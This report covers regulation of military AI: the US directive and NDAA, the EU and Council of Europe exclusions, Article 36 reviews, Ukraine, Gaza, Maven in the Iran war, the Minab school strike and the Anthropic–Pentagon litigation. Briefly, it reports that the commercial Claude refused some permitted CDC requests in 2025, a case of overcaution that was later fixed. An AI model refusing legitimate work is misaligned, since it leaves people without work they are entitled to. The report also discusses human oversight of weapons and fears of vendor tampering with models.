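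The bill for fiscal 2027 could go much further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, which would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The text would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets. The same committee wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently saw no conflict between wide adoption and binding rules.

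The House preferred to tell the Pentagon to update its own directive, and gave less detail about what the new version should contain. An early text from the House Armed Services Committee listed both a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The House passed its bill in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Some differences between the chambers remained that day, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The executive branch can change the review by itself until a law codifies it. If that law did not define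 "appropriate levels of human judgment", officials would still decide what the phrase means.

### Why European AI law leaves out the military

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission left military systems out of its first draft, in April 2021, and the member governments later added the exclusion for national security. European legislators took about three years to finish their rules for civilian AI, but they left out military AI by choice from the start, not for lack of time.

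The EU AI Act's preamble justifies excluding military AI on the grounds that the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and has separate provisions for defence policy. It adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used in military operations.

The argument from the treaty is convincing for rules on how soldiers use AI in combat, but less so for duties on companies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security when it orders telecoms companies to retain their customers' data. The AI Act also places most of its duties on companies, so legislators could arguably have applied some of them to firms that supply intelligence services. The EU has set limits in defence before. Since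 2021 the European Defence Fund has refused to fund lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control, though that rule affects only projects that apply to the fund.

The appeal to international law is limited in a different way, because no treaty deals specifically with military AI, and neither the Act nor the CCW talks cover decision-support software.

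The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to both European hospitals and armies must meet the Act's duties for that model. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not cover an army's own use of the model or a system that a company builds only for armed forces, even if that system has fewer safeguards than the public version. If a police force later uses the military system, the Act applies and the police must make sure that the system complies.

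European armies therefore benefit indirectly from civilian testing when they buy a model that is also on the open market. But testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons does not show how often it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier. The Act leaves testing for such errors to the army and its government.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it excludes matters relating to national defence. Governments also need not apply it to national security, but there they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention can therefore cover a hospital's use of a general-purpose model but not an army's use of the same model.

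The defence exclusion repeats one in the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, but the Council's human rights court does rule on military conduct. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), it found that Britain had failed to properly investigate the killing of Iraqi civilians by its soldiers. The exclusion can be defended on the ground that the court applies general rights to soldiers, whereas a convention on military AI would have drawn the Council into regulating their equipment. That legal distinction is reasonable, but it means the court can examine a death caused by military AI only after it has happened.

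### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The oldest of these rules is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article covers AI weapons, although its drafters did not have them in mind.

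More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Russia and China, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. The ICRC argues that every state should review its weapons, whether or not it has joined, because no state may use unlawful weapons. Pentagon policy requires these reviews, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous weapons.

AI makes Article 36 reviews harder. Lawyers can judge a rifle from its design and ammunition, but their opinion of an AI weapon depends on tests, which an update can make out of date. A conscientious reviewer would review the weapon again after each important update, but Article 36 does not specify when to do so. It is also disputed whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. If it does not, an army can give its planning staff a general-purpose model without any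 Article 36 review.

Reviewers in different countries may also apply different standards to the same weapon. Bruun and colleagues describe a split in the CCW talks over human control and judgment, which Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard as implicit requirements of humanitarian law and the United States regards as useful guidance on how to comply with it. An Austrian reviewer should therefore reject a weapon that allows no adequate human control, while an American reviewer could approve it if it distinguished civilians from fighters reliably enough by other means.

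### British and Chinese policy

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI. The current version dates from November 2024, twelve years after the first American directive. It is broader than that directive because it covers AI throughout defence, including decision-support software. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

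China has explained its position mostly in statements to the CCW. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published on the Lieber Institute's blog at the US Military Academy, analyses a Chinese working paper from 2022. China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it were at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in its effects, and able to evolve in ways that nobody controls. All other autonomous weapons would need only "appropriate" human involvement.

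China's proposed ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would prohibit nothing that is legal today. Mako observes that the criteria would allow many systems that China is developing. China supports a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning after agreement on definitions and the scope of the rules. It abstained on the First Committee's 2026 resolution even though the CCW's experts had by then agreed on a definition. China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09.

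American, British, NATO and Chinese officials have all adopted the word "appropriate". It allows for real differences between weapons, but it also lets each armed force judge its own compliance.

### Enforcement and compliance

| Text | Date | Military AI covered | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | 1977 | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Yes, on member states | Each state reviews its own weapons |
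| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised 2023 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | On the Pentagon, which can waive the senior review | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Chinese working paper | 2022 | Lethal autonomous weapons | No | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | None in exclusively military use | Yes, for civilian AI | European Commission and national authorities, for civilian AI |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | None | On states that ratify it, for civilian AI | Member states, who report to each other |
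| British JSP 936 | 2024 | All defence AI | Inside the Ministry of Defence | The ministry |
| US NDAA for fiscal 2026 | 2025 | Waivers for autonomous weapons, major AI systems | On the Pentagon | Congress, through reports and budgets |
| US NDAA for fiscal 2027 | Negotiated text of 8 December 2026 | Includes autonomous drone defences and uncrewed ships | Not yet law | Congress, if it passes |

In most of these cases the armed force, or the ministry above it, checks its own compliance. Courts play little part, and President Trump's order on military AI expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. Mako thinks weapons reviews are nearly impossible to verify from outside, because governments disclose so little about them and bodies such as UN fact-finding missions can examine only a few cases.

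The texts therefore show what governments have ordered, but they are poor evidence of what soldiers and engineers do. Practice can even be stricter than the rule. The former official in War on the Rocks recalled that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and that such myths have held back their development. Campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

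Better evidence would include how many weapons the Pentagon's senior officials have reviewed, how many they rejected and how often the deputy secretary waived the review. The reports that Congress has demanded should supply some of these figures. The Senate committee would also have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that autonomous weapons work as intended. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request that same year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

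## Dates of military use compared with dates of rules

Directive 3000.09 came eight years before the first reported case of a drone that may have picked out and attacked soldiers by itself. Governments were slower to make rules for software that proposes targets. The table below counts in calendar years and uses the first rule that covers each kind of AI, even if the rule also covers other kinds. This method favors governments. None of the international texts in the table is binding.

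| Kind of military AI | First documented use | First national rule | First international rule | Gap to national rule | Gap to international rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 1980 against missiles, perhaps 2020 against people | 2012, US Directive 3000.09 | 2019, CCW guiding principles | 32 years late, or 8 years early | 39 years late, or 1 year early |
| Decision-support systems | 2017, Project Maven | 2020, Pentagon ethical principles for AI | 2023, Political Declaration | 3 years late | 6 years late |
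| Purchased general-purpose models | 2023 in trials, 2024 in operations | 2024, White House memorandum | 2023, Political Declaration | 1 year late, or none | None, or 1 year early |

The gaps in the lower two rows are longer if we count only rules written specifically for each use. No international text is specifically about targeting software or chatbots that armies buy, so by the end of 2026 the gaps had reached nine years for targeting software and three for chatbots, and were still growing.

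### How firm the dates are

The 1980 date is for Phalanx, an American naval gun that automatically detects and shoots at incoming missiles. Most people who want a treaty worry about machines that attack people, and the earliest candidate for such a machine is the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Rešlová's case study for the ICRC, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the UN panel's finding that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". The panel did not establish that they attacked in this way in March 2020. It also did not establish that they killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. Howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same troops, and a Kargu-2 looks the same from the ground whether a pilot or its software is controlling it.

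*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), confirms that the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in images and video. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and broke them down into 64 tasks for its offices in 2022.

The principles had less effect than their early date suggests. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that for four of the projects, the respondent knew of no project requirement that matched the principles, and that three respondents were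 unsure whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's output. The sample is tiny, since the department counted 378 uses of AI, but for those four projects the lag between use and rules had arguably not ended in 2020.

The United Nations was slower. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI beyond autonomous weapons in December 2024, seven years after Maven began. Bruun and colleagues report that the Assembly's second resolution, passed a year later, scheduled three days of informal talks for June 2026.

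Rules for general-purpose models came soon after their military use. American officers tested several language models in an exercise in July 2023, and that September the US Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using web-based AI tools over data security concerns. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 explicitly addressed the most capable general-purpose models and came with a list of forbidden uses. By the time President Trump rescinded it in June 2026, the Pentagon had a more permissive rule for purchased models. According to GAO, responsible AI under the January 2026 strategy included freedom from limits on lawful military uses.

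### Ukraine: software for the last kilometre

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have responded with software that holds a drone on its target after the link fails. The software typically takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* cites an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, that such software raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian developers built their software by retraining publicly available AI models on combat data.

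Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone is semi-autonomous if a pilot chooses the target and the software only completes the approach. This explains much of the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons are being used in Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) asserts that armies are now deploying them there. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found mostly experiments and supporting functions, with no fully autonomous use in battle. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, placed the technology in between and called it "task-level autonomy".

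In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukrainian drone makers say they always leave the final decision to strike to a human. Companies that hope to sell abroad have a reason to say so, but one of them, Aero Center, also gives a practical reason for this practice: automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

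The numbers on use are weak. *Ukranian Drones*, a report from the front, says that a drone called the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but the figure comes from the manufacturer's pamphlet and doesn't show how many of those flights hit a target. In the one strike the report describes in detail, a Bumblebee hit the outer wall of a warehouse that human pilots had missed, and nobody could tell whether it had hurt the soldiers inside. There is no public count of how often such drones drift onto the wrong target after the link to the pilot fails, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

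### Gaza: lists of buildings and people

The Israeli army has used software to recommend targets since at least its eleven-day campaign in Gaza in May 2021. Two systems became widely known during the war that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine +972 for an April 2024 article. By their account, the system identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army approved its use after a sample check found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. In the first weeks of the war, officers often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

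The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army could require an independent check that officers finish in 20 seconds.

Nobody outside the army has been able to match the names on the list to particular strikes, so the AI's share of the civilian deaths is unknown. The officers also said that commanders set a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Even a list with no errors would have led to many civilian deaths under that limit.

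### Maven in the war on Iran

Project Maven began as a tool for sorting drone footage. Palantir, an American data company, developed it into the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. When a commander selects a target on the screen, the system suggests which unit should attack it, by what route and with which munitions. A Pentagon official said it replaced eight or nine separate systems.

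Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude contributed. Klare writes that the Pentagon merged Claude with Maven in late 2024, and that the combined system can produce ranked target lists, read damage reports after a strike and draw up new lists within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and writes that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate if different staff used the system differently.

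The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a decision-support system. By the White House's count, American forces struck over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These figures show that the armed forces used Maven on a very large scale, but they don't measure how much it added. American staff had spent decades compiling lists of fixed targets in Iran, and the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets an air force can hit in a day. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff could have prepared without Maven, which would be a useful comparison.

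Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. Livingstone cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The version that American forces used in 2026 may have been more accurate. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's September 2026 estimate of more than 100,000 users.

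### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The school stood on land that was once part of a military base. It had since been given its own walls and entrance, but American records still showed a military site.

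The explanations changed over the following months:

| When | Explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Outdated targeting data, with human error likelier than a fault in new technology | Officials describing a preliminary inquiry |
| July 2026 | Officers ignored warnings to check old intelligence again | Three unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | Old intelligence and images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Officials describing an unreleased Pentagon review |

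In March, The Washington Post (2026) also reported that, according to people familiar with the targeting, the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources went further and argued that AI would probably have prevented the strike. Reviewers overlooked changes in the satellite images, and a simple internet search would have found the school. On this account, staff had chosen the compound as a target in advance, and Maven's AI mostly helps with moving or unknown targets.

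The July reports make it harder to blame the software alone. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and officers bypassed them for "expediency". If so, the software flagged old data, and people under time pressure overrode the warnings.

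In September, Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon review again linked AI to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, but its headline is stronger than its summary, since the review listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. The findings are also more consistent with the March accounts than they first appear, because human analysts can fail to update a record and a fast system can then pass it to a missile crew before anyone checks it again.

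Nobody outside the inquiry can say whether software or a person put the school on that day's list, how long the last reviewer looked at it, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, investigators gave their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the war. The Pentagon had not released them by late November.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence in the strike as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that humanitarian law requires. A more exact rule would have forbidden staff to add a site to a strike list until someone had checked a recent image. But officers who dismissed warnings from their own software might have ignored that rule too, unless the software blocked the strike until someone did the check.

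### From ChatGPT to the Pentagon's desktops

Most of the large AI companies restricted military use of their models when they first released them to the public. They loosened those limits within about two years.

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT | November 2022 | 0 |
| OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | January 2024 | 13 |
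| Meta opens its Llama models to American defence agencies | November 2024 | 23 |
| Claude becomes part of Maven | Late 2024 | About 24 |
| Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | February 2025 | 26 |
| Pentagon contracts for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | June and July 2025 | 30 to 31 |
| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, opens | December 2025 | 36 |
| Pentagon reports 1.5 million users of commercial AI | June 2026 | 42 |

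OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and attributed its policy change partly to its work on cyber defence with a Pentagon research agency. Meta changed its policy three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta's terms forbade this, but anyone can download Llama, so the company had no practical way to stop them. Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven.

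The four 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each. GenAI.mil launched with Google's Gemini and was available to all six branches of the armed forces, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said 80,000 of its staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million did six months later. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, calculates that the 1.5 million are about 43 per cent of the workforce. These figures do not show how often staff use the tools or for what.

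The military adopted Claude and Gemini roughly two years after their launches. Claude became publicly available in March 2023 and joined Maven about 20 months later. Gemini appeared in December 2023 and reached the whole department after 24 months. The Pentagon's 30-day target is far shorter, but the department can already move quickly. After rejecting Anthropic's contract limits and barring the company, the department planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, also lists a drone project that went from development to trained operators in 90 days.

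The corporate bans were rules too, and they came before the Pentagon adopted the models. They lasted only until the companies changed their minds, which happened before the large contracts. The prospect of contracts may have caused the changes, as may competition with China or a shift in Silicon Valley's attitude to defence work. The dates alone can't distinguish between these causes.

Much of the use is routine. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Another official called a report written with GenAI.mil his team's best in five years, but he was promoting the tool. Congress relies heavily on such reports to supervise military AI, so it has some reason to ask who checks them.

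### Reading the reports

A system may have been in use before its first documented use. If an army used it in secret before a journalist found out, the true lag between use and rule is longer than the table shows, or, where the rule came first, the gap is shorter. Armed forces can also keep rules secret. The Israeli army, for example, refers to internal directives on targeting that it hasn't published. The gaps in the table could therefore be too long or too short.

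Nearly everyone who describes these systems has an interest in making them look good or bad. Palantir and the drone makers sell them. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, praised AI for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, while other officials were telling reporters that new technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab strike. Officials gain from crediting AI with successes and blaming old databases for failures, and campaigners have the opposite incentive. Statements are more credible when they go against the speaker's interest, so the best evidence here includes the Israeli officers' account of their own 20-second checks and the Pentagon review's criticism of the department's reliance on AI.

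The public may learn less from the Pentagon's AI office in future. The Pentagon has renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts said the new office should publish the kind of information its predecessor did.

### Would earlier rules have been better?

Some argue that governments were right to wait, because rules written before a technology is in use tend to misjudge it. Directive 3000.09 gives this argument some support, because it concentrated on weapons, while the AI that American forces used most heavily in Iran was decision-support software. OpenAI's original ban, another early rule, was clumsy because it covered all military uses, including defence against hackers.

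Early bans can also lead to more deaths. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who called for moratoria in 2013, recorded the view that rejecting autonomous weapons might fail to protect life if machines could follow the law better than soldiers do. Rešlová includes the passage in her case study. The argument depends on evidence that did not exist in 2013 and is still scarce because armed forces publish little about their errors.

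The argument for waiting is stronger against rules about particular machines than against general duties. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, fits the Ukrainian drones well because it depends on who chose the target rather than how the drone steers. A duty to check old intelligence could have been written without forecasting AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its maps and databases did not show that the embassy had moved three years earlier. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing procedures. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

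## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract limits

No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after a senior review. From 2024, Anthropic supplied its widely used AI model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies under two contractual conditions. The agencies could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. For about two years, the first condition was the firmest limit on putting Claude into autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both conditions, the company refused, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work.

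The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

### How the limits worked

Anthropic had already loosened its terms to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The two remaining limits were only contract terms. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test and then install. After that, the company cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users type, so it would probably not have found out if an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon.

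The contract limits could not have stopped an operation in progress, and they depended on officials choosing to honour them, so they were weaker than the public argument suggested. Separately, Claude's training can lead it to decline a request without Anthropic's involvement. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a different version, made for national security work.

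Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Better models could remove that objection. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and removing that objection would require new law.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

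The talks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude for its chatbot service GenAI.mil. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by including an "any lawful use" requirement in his AI strategy. In the relevant passage, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

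Most of the specific rules on autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own policy, so the word "lawful" does not set a fixed limit. Under the new wording, the department could put Claude into an autonomous weapon once the weapon had passed the directive's review, which officials can waive or rewrite. Anthropic's ban mattered to both sides because it would have stayed the same whatever officials did.

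Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

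Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war on Iran, in which American forces reportedly used Claude, began the following day.

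Hegseth signed the formal designation afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the day before. Michael was also the official negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

In his memo, Michael objected to the limits, to Anthropic's statements in the press and to an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. He also accused the company of seeking a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any other part in operational decisions. The reported need to call Anthropic is still the Pentagon's best factual point, because having to phone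 a supplier during a crisis would constrain a commander.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes against it. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims, relying on three main legal grounds. She ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the essential facts.

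The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin found that it was, because Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and Michael's memo had cited its public statements as a reason to distrust it. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. It argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty and was penalized only when it rejected a contract term. That is a reasonable point, since the refusal and the publicity came so close together. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance in that time, and had recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

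The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally requires notice and a chance to reply before the government takes away a legal right. Anthropic got neither before it lost the right to compete for federal work. A reply could have changed the result, because the memo was based on the assumption that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By the summer, the government had stopped defending that assumption.

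**Arbitrary agency action.** Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency decisions that go beyond the law or lack a reasoned basis. The statute in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and the wrong official had assessed the risk. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all commerce with Anthropic.

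The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. The concern is serious because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies equally to every other supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs.

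Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling protects a company from retaliation for arguing for contract limits, but it leaves the Pentagon "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon may therefore lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a company that sets no limits.

### The appeals case in Washington

| | California | Washington |
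|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Statute behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The government-wide ban, the ban on commerce with contractors and the designation | A second designation |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
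| Next step | Government appeal expected | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The Washington judges were more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the second designation, which Hegseth had also made on 3 March (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

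Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), they found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. They also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law.

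The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to portray Anthropic as an adversary. The Washington judges were also reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to defend than a government-wide ban. The courts also disagreed about how much the Pentagon had to explain. Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage. According to the summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington majority left it to the secretary to weigh the risks of new technology.

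If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a limit may lose business from other contractors as well as its own contract. MeriTalk reported that the designation stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping the company's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic was a party to the case, and its estimate included the effects of the wider bans that Lin struck down.

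Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing by the full appeals court that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk.

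The D.C. Circuit case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear it because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. In the California case, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, which was still in effect in late September.

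### Who should decide?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed a brief for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology taking the contract but keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure how they may use the technology.

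There is also a democratic argument against such limits, which is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier set its own ethical limits on its products, the armed forces would have to follow different private rules for each one. People who like Anthropic's limits might dislike another company's, which could, for example, forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally.

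Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed that a developer knows where its product fails and may refuse to sell it for those uses. This argument supports a warning better than a ban, because the Pentagon does its own tests and could decide to accept the risk. The case for a ban is that civilians, who have no say in the contract, would bear much of that risk.

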